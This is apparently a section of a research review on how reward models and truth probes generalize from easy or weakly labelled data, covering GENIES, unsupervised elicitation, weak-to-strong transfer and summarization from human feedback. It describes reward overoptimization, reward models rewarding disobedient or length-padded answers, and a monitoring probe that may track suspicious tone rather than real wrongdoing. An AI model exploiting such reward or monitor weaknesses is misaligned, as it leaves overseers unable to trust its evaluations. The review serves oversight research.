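The low correlations also partly reflect the choice of data. The MATH questions all came from level 5, so the dataset's own difficulty levels could not vary. Grade and length are also only rough proxies for human difficulty, whereas the model estimates came from actual answers. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) uses difficulty values from field tests with students, which would make a fairer comparison. For competition maths, *RIDE* (2025) found a moderate correlation of −0.52 between human-rated difficulty and models' accuracy. Hase and colleagues also found that average accuracy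 fell as questions got harder on nearly every human measure. This can be true despite the low correlations, because a weak relationship across individual questions can still produce a clear difference between group averages.

The two papers' different definitions of difficulty partly explain their different results. If grade is a poor guide to which questions are hard for a model, then the "easy" and "hard" sets in Hase and colleagues' experiments contained similar mixtures of questions that were easy and hard for the model, and good transfer between them is unsurprising. But their one model-based measure also gave high recovery, so the definitions can't be the whole explanation. The training also differed, since Hase and colleagues gave base models a few examples or light fine-tuning, while Kordi and colleagues retrained all the parameters of models that could already follow instructions.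 Lin and colleagues, working on planning problems, found that training on easy instances improved results on hard ones with every method they tried except plain supervised fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used.

The mismatch partly helps anyone collecting labels. A label's cost and accuracy depend on how hard people find the question, so the ball question would be cheap to label reliably, and its label would teach a model something it doesn't know.

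### When hard training data works better

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, trained models on a tenth of the available questions and compared ways of choosing that tenth. On GSM8K, training three models on the questions they most often failed raised their accuracy by 34 to 39 points, compared with 3 to 15 points for the questions they most often got right.

The main reason is the training algorithm, GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and rewards each answer relative to the others in its group. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them. For Qwen3-4B, 34% of the training steps on hard questions had mixed results, compared with 4% on easy ones. With a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, even the easy questions gave more mixed results, and the gains were much closer, at 40 and 37 points. Pikus and colleagues also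 report better transfer to a harder competition, but the difference was one question out of 15.

A reward model trained on comparisons also learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so it too may learn more from hard examples. However, "hard" here means hard for the model, and the answer key was equally reliable for every question. When people have to judge expert work, the hard cases are the ones they struggle to judge, so their labels are less reliable on those cases.

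The amount of data matters as well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on up to 128,000 maths solutions at each of seven levels of difficulty. The best level rose as the training set grew. They explain this with a bound on the error that has, leaving out smaller terms, the form

test loss ≤ training loss + C√(K/n) + C·D,

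where C is the largest possible loss, n is the number of examples, K measures how far training moves the model from its starting point, and D is the distance between the training and test distributions. Harder examples may require a bigger change, which raises K, but they bring the training data closer to a hard test, which lowers D. More data shrinks only the middle term, so a large training set makes the mismatch D relatively more important. The bound doesn't prove that harder data raises K, which is Liu and colleagues' interpretation. It does fit the results of Hase and colleagues, who never used more than 320 examples and so worked where easy data should do best.

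A model's size also limits which questions it can learn from. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found that for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, GRPO on the easier questions alone matched GRPO on the full set. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained models to imitate a stronger teacher and found that training on very easy or very hard questions generally gave worse results than training on a varied mixture.

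### An invented labelling budget

Suppose a developer has 1,000 units to spend. An easy label costs 1 unit and is wrong 5% of the time. A hard label costs 5 units and is wrong 25% of the time.

| | Easy labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels bought | 1,000 | 200 |
| Error rate | 5% | 25% |
| Weight per label, (1 − 2 × error rate)² | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Effective labels | 810 | 50 |

The weight comes from *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024). When a fraction ε of comparisons is flipped at random, the paper's bound on the trained policy's error is proportional to (1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of comparisons. So n noisy labels give the same bound as n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. Each wrong label cancels a right one, so when 25% of labels are wrong, only half the labels remain after cancellation, and squaring that half gives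 0.25. The approximation treats a bound as the actual error and assumes that flips are random and equally likely for every item.

The easy labels have a 16-fold advantage. An easy label may be worth less than an equally clean hard label when the test is hard, but its relative worth would have to fall to 50/810, or about 6%, to cancel that advantage.

Hase and colleagues' experiments suggest a much smaller loss. With linear probes, training on easy data usually gave better results when hard labels cost twice as much, which implies that an easy label was worth at least half a hard one. On MMLU, easy labels with 10% errors gave better results than the same number of hard labels with 20% errors. Those error rates correspond to weights of 0.64 and 0.36, so an easy label was worth at least 56% of a hard one.

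But treating poor transfer as a fixed discount per label is optimistic. If the model learns a rule that is wrong for hard items, buying more easy labels won't reduce the resulting loss of accuracy. Suppose that a model trained on only 50 hard labels loses 10 points of accuracy because it has so few, and that this loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. With 810 easy labels the loss is 2.5 points, so easy labels are better only if poor transfer lowers accuracy by less than 7.5 points. With ten times the budget, the losses from having too few labels are 3.2 points for hard labels and 0.8 for easy ones, and the break-even falls to 2.4. If easy labels recovered 70% of the 8.5 points that examples added on MMLU, poor transfer would lower accuracy by about 2.6 points. Easy labels would then be better at the smaller budget, and hard labels slightly better at the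 larger one.

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) observed a switch of this kind, though between poor and good labels rather than easy and hard questions. Good labels cost 1 unit each, and labels from a small language model cost 0.1. Buying only poor labels worked best with budgets up to 64 units, a mixture worked best in the middle range, and buying only good labels worked best from 1,024 units. The weighting formula can't produce this switch because it gives poor labels the same relative value at any budget. If they were 75% accurate, ten of them would always count as 2.5 clean labels, for the price of one good label. A likely reason for the switch is that a small model's mistakes are not random, so a larger model trained on enough of its labels learns some of the mistakes too.

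The formula also suits comparisons better than worked solutions. In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) fine-tuned a model either on solutions to hard maths problems or on solutions to easier parts of the same problems. Training on hard solutions with wrong final answers 90% of the time led to scores about 11 points higher on MATH than training on easier solutions with wrong answers 10% of the time. A solution of a dozen steps can contain mostly sound reasoning even if its final answer is wrong, but a wrong comparison contains nothing else to learn from.

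For comparisons, the assumption that flips are random is probably the weakest part of the calculation. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a training loss that estimates the chance of a flip for each item separately, ignores items where that chance is 50%, and reverses the label where it is higher. Such items can exist even when the average error rate is well below 50%. If people mislabel 75 of 100 hard pairs 5% of the time and the other 25 pairs 85% of the time, perhaps because a polished bluff misleads them, the average error rate is still 25%. More labels on those 25 pairs would teach a reward model to prefer the bluff.

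## Tests built to show what a reward model has learned

In the invented example of accuracy and polish, a test made only of pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other more polished would distinguish the reward models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends the same kind of test for truth probes, which are trained to predict from a language model's internal state whether a statement is true.

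*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) presents 69 distribution shifts for testing what reward models have learned. Each shift pairs a training dataset with a test dataset that differs from it in a chosen way. Every example has an instruction and two responses, one of which follows the instruction better. To make the main reward models, the researchers replaced the output layer of LLaMA-30B, an open language model from 2023, with an untrained one that gives a single score. They then fine-tuned the model on about 650 examples with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters.

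The shifts fall into eight categories. Six contain "extreme" shifts, which are large changes of subject or form that don't target any particular mistake. The other two contain "probing" shifts, each designed to reveal a specific wrong rule.

| Type | Category | Example of training data | Example of test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Skill | Python problems | US history questions |
| Extreme | Difficulty | Easy pattern puzzles | Hard pattern puzzles |
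| Extreme | Response quality | Poor answers against worse ones | Pairs of better answers |
| Extreme | Similarity to pretraining text | Ordinary Python | Python with altered syntax |
| Extreme | Encoding | Instructions in English | Instructions in Spanish |
| Extreme | Context | Maths questions | Fiction with a character who is good at maths |
| Probing | Unwanted personas | General instructions | Instructions that mention a reward for disobeying |
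| Probing | Spurious cues | Pairs where the better answer is shorter | Pairs where the better answer is longer |

ChatGPT wrote all or part of the material in most of the datasets. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven of them agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average. The lowest agreement, 61%, was for picking which of two Reddit comments got more upvotes.

### Separating poor transfer from missing knowledge

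A reward model may do badly on Spanish instructions because its training did not carry over, or because the underlying language model knows little Spanish. Clymer and colleagues separate the two with a measure called elicitation. A second measure, differential elicitation, also subtracts what the model could do without any training on preferences:

elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

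S is the reward model's accuracy on the test set after training only on the training set. T is its accuracy after fine-tuning on examples from the test distribution, an estimate of what it is capable of. Z is the accuracy of a rule that needs no fine-tuning and picks the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the one whose words the original language model predicts better on average.

One reward model was trained on Python problems and then judged answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its accuracy S was 58.8%, with T at 93.9% and Z at 40.7%. Elicitation was therefore 58.8/93.9, or 63%, and differential elicitation was (58.8 − 40.7)/93.9, or 19%. The elicitation figure is only 10 percentage points above what random guessing would achieve, since guessing would get half the pairs right and so reach 53%.

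T is only an estimate, because fine-tuning on the test distribution can teach the model something new or let it exploit an accidental cue in the test set. When the researchers knew of such a cue, they measured T on a cleaned version of the data.

### Good transfer across subjects, poor transfer on the traps

The reward models did well on the extreme shifts. Those trained on Python problems were 84% accurate on US history questions, an elicitation of 87%. Those trained on easy Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver completes a pattern of shapes, were 75% accurate on much harder ones. Those trained on ordinary Python reached 96% elicitation on Python with altered syntax. The average across the extreme shifts was 85%.

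LLaMA-30B averaged 53% on the probing shifts, about what guessing would give. Training sets that transferred well to distant subjects often did badly on the probing shifts.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (S) | Low-perplexity rule (Z) | Capability (T) | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Instructions that mention a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% | 50% |
| US history | Instructions that ask for an unhelpful answer | 12.4% | 13.8% | 100% | 12% |
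| Pattern puzzles | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% | 13% |
| Pattern puzzles | Cases that tempt a model to pander to the user | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% | 98% |

In a simplified example of the first test, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capitals, but the prompt also offers $100 for an answer in capitals. Clymer and colleagues write that a reward model trained on general instructions and exam questions preferred blatantly disobedient answers in such cases. Their detailed results show that it was only as accurate as random guessing, so it preferred the disobedient answer about half the time. This is still a clear failure, since the same language model could get over 90% right after training on such cases.

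The second test produced a more consistent error. When an instruction asked for an unhelpful answer, the reward model usually gave the helpful one a higher score. With ordinary instructions, the response that best follows the instruction is also the most helpful one, so the history questions could not have taught the model which of the two qualities to score.

In the shift from short to long answers, every preferred response was shorter than its rival in training and longer in the test. LoRA's differential elicitation was 0.00, compared with 0.52 for random guessing. Since guessing gets half the pairs right, the reward model must have ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round.

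Clymer and colleagues then replaced some of the training examples with ones from the test distribution. For one test of pandering, replacing 6 of 650 examples raised accuracy dramatically. On the short-to-long shift, the reward model still scored short answers higher even when 10% of its training pairs contradicted that rule. Its training loss had fallen almost to zero, so it may have memorised the exceptions.

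In one extreme shift, Clymer and colleagues trained a reward model to tell poor answers to general instructions from even worse ones, then tested it on pairs of better answers. It did worse than random guessing, with a differential elicitation of 0.09 against 0.38. This shift resembles the problem that easy labels are supposed to solve, because people who can reliably judge only weak answers would supply that kind of training data.

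### The pull of familiar text

A reward model's accuracy on a test set correlated strongly with the low-perplexity rule's accuracy on the same set (r = 0.7). The reward models agreed with that rule on 70% of test examples and with the correct labels on only 66%. This is surprising because the new output layer starts with random weights, and reversing the training labels would have reversed its scores.

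Missing knowledge doesn't explain the pattern, since T was close to 100% for most test sets. The evidence that the models learned predictability as a shortcut is also weak. The shortcut would often have worked in training, because there are many ways to get an answer wrong and few ways to get it right, so correct answers tend to be easier to predict. The rule picked the better response in 78% of the training examples for extreme shifts. But reward models trained where the rule worked best were only slightly more likely to repeat its mistakes (r = 0.2). If the models had learned to use perplexity itself, this correlation should have turned negative when the researchers trained on datasets where the rule was usually wrong, but it only disappeared.

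Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning most easily picks up features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, though they describe their evidence as weak. Later work supports the general idea that pretraining influences reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma language models on identical comparisons, then scored single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about individual success, and the Gemma versions to words about love and friendship. The original language models' word probabilities differed in the same way.

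Reducing that difference substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then a similar gap remained between Qwen and the other two. The GENIES reward models had about 650 examples each, so some of their failures may come from too little data. More comparisons would help only if they included cases that contradict the persona, which ordinary instructions rarely do.

### Larger models, other methods and newer tests

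Clymer and colleagues compared models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Larger models were more accurate on the extreme shifts but not, on average, on the probing shifts. More of their mistakes also matched those of the low-perplexity rule. A larger model is better at applying both the right rule and the wrong one, so size alone doesn't determine which one it uses after fine-tuning.

The researchers built the GENIES benchmark to compare training methods, using 15 varied shifts on which standard fine-tuning did poorly. Mass Mean Shift performed best. It averages the model's internal activations over good responses and over bad ones, takes the difference between the averages as a direction, and picks the response in a new pair that lies further along that direction. Its average differential elicitation was 12%, compared with 4% for LoRA. The highest possible score was 48%, because the low-perplexity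 rule already achieved about half of what the models were capable of, so Mass Mean Shift achieved a quarter of the available gain. On 6 of the 15 shifts, its accuracy was close to or below chance.

LoRA had been more accurate on ordinary held-out examples, at 94% against 86%, so a developer who relied on those would have chosen the method that did worse on the benchmark. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to LoRA, because the researchers had picked the shifts on which it failed. Across the extreme shifts the two methods tied at 7%, and across the probing shifts the gap was 14% to 9%.

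LLaMA-30B is an old model, but newer reward models fail similar tests. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined surface features such as verbosity, jargon and vagueness, and found that reward models and language-model judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 reward models adapt to what a prompt asks for. Each item has four answers in different styles and four prompts, each with a different right answer. For example, one prompt about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a workshop.

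A reward model that gives the same answer the top score whatever the prompt would be right for one prompt in four. The best model tested was right 49.27% of the time, so it was clearly using the prompts, but it still gave a wrong answer the top score for about half of them. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, and people checked only a fifth of the items by hand, so some of the errors may come from mistakes in the benchmark.

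### When something else is more noticeable than the truth

The GENIES tests change what the better response looks like. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, added a feature that is unrelated to the truth but easy for the model to notice. They had correct labels for an easy task, saying whether one number is larger than another, but none for the hard task.

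The researchers trained a linear probe on these easy labels. For each claim, the method appends "True", records the language model's internal state, and does the same with "False". It subtracts the average state for each ending, so that the difference between the two states reflects the claim rather than the added word. The probe's score is that difference measured along a learned direction. Training adjusts the direction so that correct number comparisons score high and incorrect ones score low. The researchers hoped it would also separate true from false claims on harder subjects. They compared this probe with methods that use no labels.

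The first test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. In one version, the prompt included a claim that a professor had given the answer reached by one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers changed the punctuation of one solution instead, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy. Changing the tense lowered most methods' accuracy by no more than 2 points.

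Some of the loss with the professor may reflect a sensible habit of trusting professors, who are right about school maths far more than half the time. The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, also had to judge each pair without writing out any reasoning. But the result is still a problem for anyone who wants a check on human beliefs, because a probe that follows experts will repeat their mistakes.

LIAR is a set of political statements, each labelled separately for whether it is factually correct and whether it leans left or right. In the version that Canavan and colleagues used, the two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, almost every method, including the probe trained on numbers, still produced scores that matched political leaning better than correctness. The exceptions were methods that combine many directions found without labels. A model of this size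 may lack the knowledge to judge whether many of the statements are true, whereas it can often detect their politics from the wording.

Results were similar on Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, all but one of the methods matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. The exception this time was a prompting method. The combinations that had resisted political leaning did not resist toxicity, so a remedy that works for one distracting feature may fail for another.

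Truth probes do transfer in some cases. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any of five types of true and false statement worked well on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model agrees with a user against its own knowledge. Training on all the types together worked on all of them. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) attributes part of such failures to differences in prompt format. When both tasks used identical templates, the directions for lying and for sycophancy overlapped substantially but were not the same. Format can't fully explain the results of Canavan and colleagues, because adding the professor's opinion to otherwise unchanged GSM8K prompts lowered accuracy.

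### Questions with no right answer

Some items a reward model scores may have no correct answer, or none the model could know. Canavan and colleagues simulated this by mixing GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as views on the right to bear arms. They rewrote the opinions so that none could count as objectively right or wrong. A good method should give high scores to correct maths, low scores to incorrect maths and middling scores to the opinions.

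They measured this with "relative confidence", the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences among the maths items:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Var(G) and Var(P) are the variances of the scores for GSM8K and for the political claims, and μ_G and μ_P are the averages. If the standard deviation is 2 for the GSM8K scores and 1 for the political scores, and the averages are equal, the result is 2/2.5, or 80%. If both sets of scores have the same standard deviation and average, the result is 50%.

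With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, some methods were good at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones, but relative confidence was below 60% for every method that used only easy labels or none. If the average scores for maths and political opinions were equal, a value of 60% would mean that the scores for political opinions varied about 82% as much as those for maths. A companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), describes how some of the methods went wrong. One marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Others had learned to tell maths from politics, a distinction unrelated to truth. This second kind of failure is partly due to the artificial mixture, since real data would seldom combine two such different kinds of item.

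Every number comparison has a right answer, so the easy labels included no examples where the probe should be unsure. In an extra experiment that used correct labels for the maths, the researchers also trained a probe with a target halfway between true and false for the opinions, and it performed well. This fix requires knowing in advance which questions have no right answer.

### From one preference dataset to another

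The tests so far use features that researchers chose or inserted. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests how well reward models transfer between ordinary preference datasets, which differ from one another in many ways at once. It uses three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, training on one at a time and testing on the others in the same group.

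Their labels also came from an imperfect judge. A small "teacher" model learned from the correct labels on half of the training data and then labelled the other half. A larger "student" learned only from the teacher's labels, in the way that a capable system might learn from people who judge less well than it could. The researchers did this with Llama and Qwen models and used three measures, all in percentage points:

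- **Source gain** is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the dataset used for training.
- **Transfer gain** is the same difference on a new dataset.
- **Net transfer** is the transfer gain minus any accuracy the student lost, relative to the teacher, on the training dataset.

The proposed remedy, representation anchoring, limits how far training can change the student's internal state. It keeps a frozen copy of the original language model and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

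loss = preference loss + λ × mean squared difference between hidden states

The hidden states here are the lists of numbers that each model's last layer computes for the words of a response. Le and colleagues suspected that training on a single dataset replaces broadly useful features with ones specific to that dataset. The penalty discourages such changes but still allows those that improve the fit to the labels. It acts on internal states, whereas the KL penalty on a policy acts on outputs.

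These are the accuracies for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, standard training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, extra reward for confidence | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Student, anchored | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model, correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
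| Large model, correct labels from the test dataset | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

On Anthropic Helpful, standard training gave a transfer gain of 1.5 points and anchoring gave 8.2. The student with an extra reward for confident predictions gained 8.1 points there but lost 2.1 on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer was 5.9. Across all datasets and both model families, anchoring was best or tied for best among four methods in 41 of 60 comparisons. It added about 14% to training time in the run the researchers measured.

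Anchoring can't fix the loss from training on one dataset and testing on another, as the last two rows of the table show. Even with correct HelpSteer3 labels, the large model reached only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, nearly 12 points below a model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels. Averaged over all 24 transfers, the anchored students fell 5.45 points short of models trained on the test dataset. Training on correct labels from the original dataset would still have left a gap of 5.22 points. Anchoring removed most of the loss due to the teacher's mistakes, but that loss was only 1.15 points under standard training, smaller than the loss from changing datasets.

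In one transfer, the anchored Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, 2.6 points below its teacher. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to did not help. A large model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels also scored below the teacher.

The best penalty strength is also uncertain. Le and colleagues tried λ at 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and the smallest value generally worked best. The ideal value may be even smaller, but λ = 0 is standard training, which did worse overall.

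Several things could cause the remaining gap. Prompts in HelpSteer3 are more than three times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful, and the labels in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4, not people. Judges may also have different preferences, in which case a reward model that has correctly learned the preferences in one dataset should disagree with those in another. Le and colleagues note that their experiments can't separate these causes. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives evidence that coverage matters. Reward models trained on two datasets whose comparisons had little connection to those in UltraFeedback did worse on UltraFeedback than a model trained on a better-connected dataset, although they had learned to separate good answers from bad by a reasonable margin.

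The teacher in these experiments labelled the kind of data it had trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, studied teachers that label unfamiliar data, which is closer to the position of people asked to judge work outside their expertise. A teacher trained on clean photographs labelled images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as a poor camera might produce. For 11 of them, the student was less accurate than the teacher.

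Le and colleagues also checked whether better accuracy helped the reward model select better responses. On UltraFeedback, the reward model trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four responses 45.2% of the time with standard training and 48.9% with anchoring. They did not use the scores to train a policy.

### Can artificial tests predict what nobody can check?

Clymer and colleagues defend their tests by comparing them to the wind tunnels and pressure chambers that engineers use to test aircraft parts before flight. A reward model's accuracy can't be measured directly on tasks that nobody can judge, but they argue that if developers can control how reward models generalize across many artificial shifts, they are more likely to be able to do so when it matters.

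Some of their results support this. Across the 69 shifts, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracies had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the 13-billion model and 0.74 with those of the 3-billion model. Developers could therefore save compute by testing a method on a small model before using it on a larger one. But the models differed in size by only a factor of ten. Each correlation also compared two models on the same shifts, so it does not show that success on one shift predicts success on another. The contrast between the extreme and probing results suggests that it often does not.

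The wind tunnel comparison is also limited. Engineers can apply results from a small model wing to a full-sized one because they know from fluid mechanics which quantities must match, but nobody has a comparable theory of which features an artificial shift must share with a real one. Clymer and colleagues point out one important difference between their artificial shifts and real ones. A language model can do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgment, so a method that works on those tasks may fail where human judgment is wrong. They add that their benchmark measures average accuracy, which is not enough for a reward model used to train a policy.

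Failures on these tests are easier to interpret than successes. The short-to-long result shows that a reward model can learn length instead of quality when length correlates with the labels, and a developer can look for the same correlation in real data. A good score rules out only the wrong rules that the test covers. The failure rate doesn't estimate how often a reward model will fail in use, because the test cases were chosen to mislead it.

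Canavan and colleagues are most concerned about failures that nobody would notice. Their example is a system that looks for AI models breaking the law in ways people would miss. Suppose it flags 2 transcripts out of 10,000. The models may be almost entirely law-abiding, or the system's probe may be tracking how suspicious a transcript sounds. Without labels, nobody can tell from the count which is true. Nobody could use elicitation or transfer gain to find out, because calculating them requires correct answers for the test set.

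They recommend testing methods on datasets that reproduce the difficulties expected in a particular use, and warn that real tasks may contain difficulties missing from their own datasets. In the monitoring example, developers could plant transcripts of illegal conduct written in an innocent tone and check whether the system flags them. This test would reveal a probe that tracks tone, but not one that misses a kind of crime the developers hadn't thought to include.

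## Summaries: from Reddit posts to news articles and whole books

Summaries can't be checked against an answer key, and judging them takes more work when the original text is longer. Two OpenAI studies, published a year apart with several authors in common, dealt with longer texts in different ways. One applied a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. The other split whole books into passages short enough that people could judge a summary of each in minutes.

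### From Reddit posts to news

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The posts had at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models had to keep their summaries under 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. Labellers first read the summaries alone and wrote down what they thought they meant, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then read the post and chose the better summary.

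The researchers trained reward models on these choices, then trained policies against the reward models using PPO with a KL penalty. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. For a policy ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posts' authors, the figure was 43%.

The policies also did well on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers gave the 6.7B policy's news summaries an average of 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.41 for a Reddit policy without human feedback and 5.40 for a policy trained on news summaries. But OpenAI's account of the work, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, explains that all the reinforcement learning used Reddit posts. The reward model therefore never guided training on news, and these ratings show only that the policy's skill carried over.

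Stiennon and colleagues tested the reward model separately. They took pairs of summaries from the same policy and measured how often different judges agreed with a labeller's choice.

| Summaries compared | Another labeller | 6.7B reward model | Picking the longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, policy without human feedback | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| Reddit, policy with human feedback | 60.4% | 62.3% | 55.8% |
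| News, policy trained on news | 66.9% | 66.5% | 62.4% |

On news, the reward model agreed with labellers almost as often as they agreed with one another. This makes it about as good as one labeller, which is some way short of perfect. Suppose each labeller independently picks the better summary with probability p, and all pairs are equally hard. Two labellers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

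An agreement rate of 66.9% implies that p is about 79%. By the same reasoning, a reward model that agrees with a labeller 66.5% of the time is right about 78% of the time.

Length could account for much of the reward model's success on news, where it beat the rule of picking the longer summary by only 4.1 points, compared with 12.8 on Reddit (last column). A smaller test suggests that the model had learned more than a preference for longer summaries. On about 40 news pairs that at least three people had judged, it matched their combined choice 80% of the time, while the length rule did so 57.5% of the time, though with standard errors of 6 and 8 points.

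News was also a fairly easy test. The Reddit-trained policies read at most 512 tokens of an article, the same limit as for posts, so the subject and style changed much more than the length. The models had also seen news articles in pretraining. News articles tend to put the main points first, and copying the first three sentences earned an average rating of 6.23, higher than any of the models or the news sites' reference summaries, which averaged 5.54.

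The smaller reward model had learned at least one bias from its training data. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, so a good summary often ends with a question. The researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3B reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher about two thirds of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for the 6.7B model.

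### What stronger optimization did

To find out how far they could optimize the score, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier 1.3B reward model with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared the results with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labellers preferred them less often, although the reward model predicted the opposite, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

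The final policies had a KL divergence of 14 to 18 from their starting point, while the published examples of overoptimization come from a policy at about 250. The writer of one post complains about a replacement worker who watches Netflix all day, and the policy's summary begins "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons" and ends with a misspelt plea for help. Summaries of unrelated posts repeat many of the same phrases, including the plea. The plea may be an exaggerated form of the preference for asking advice. The summaries still give a rough idea of what each post was about.

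This experiment used Reddit posts, the kind of text the reward model was trained on, so it doesn't show how far summaries of news articles could be optimized against the model before they got worse.

### How to summarize a book in pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, wanted summaries of novels. Their training books averaged more than 100,000 words, and a labeller needed over 12 hours to read one. The policies, versions of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. The researchers therefore divided the task:

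1. A fixed program cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, where possible at a paragraph or chapter break.
2. The policy summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees its summaries of earlier passages, so that it has some idea of the story so far.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the policy summarizes the result in at most 192 tokens. A typical book now consists of about 20 summaries.
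4. The program joins up to eight of the new summaries at a time and the policy summarizes those, in at most 384 tokens. This repeats until one summary covers the book, usually after four rounds of summarizing in all.

To collect training data for individual steps, the researchers ran their best existing model to produce the inputs, picked a step, and had labellers either write a summary or choose between two from the policy. Labellers read the passage when the step was to summarise one, but at later steps they read the joined summaries and judged the new summary against those, without consulting the book. They usually made three comparisons for each passage they read, which brought the average time for a passage-level comparison down to 1.8 minutes.

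One policy learned all the steps, with a separate reward for each. Training started with the opening passages of books, then added the first summary of summaries, and later covered the whole procedure. It followed this order because later steps need reasonable inputs, which early versions of the policy could not provide.

Splitting removes most of the length gap for the reward model, which never has to judge a summary of more than a few pages of text. But it creates a different gap, because later steps take the policy's own summaries as input, and these change whenever the policy does. Poor inputs also make labels worse, since labellers agreed with one another less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Even at the passage level, reward modelling worked less well than on Reddit posts, and Wu and colleagues concluded that they should have started with shorter passages.

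### Asking people who had read the book

For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's summaries and the models'. At 12 hours per book for each labeller, the reading alone took about 960 hours.

Over 5% of the best 175B model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. The models' summaries often read like a list of events.

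Ratings for whole-book summaries were also lower than ratings for any individual step, because errors accumulate. If each round of summarizing had a 90% chance of keeping an important point, four rounds would keep it only 66% of the time. A labeller checking each step would see a policy that does well, even though the final summary would leave out about a third of the important points.

Policies trained only to summarize a book's opening passages and combine those summaries did about as well on whole books as policies trained on every step. This looks like successful transfer from easy to hard, but it may partly reflect problems with training on every step. The last 175B model trained that way was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers could not explain why or rule out a bug.

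### Errors that splitting cannot catch

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the policy saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller who saw only the same passage could reasonably accept that. The labeller at the next step sees only the mistaken summary, and will mark down a new summary for leaving out something as important as a marriage proposal.

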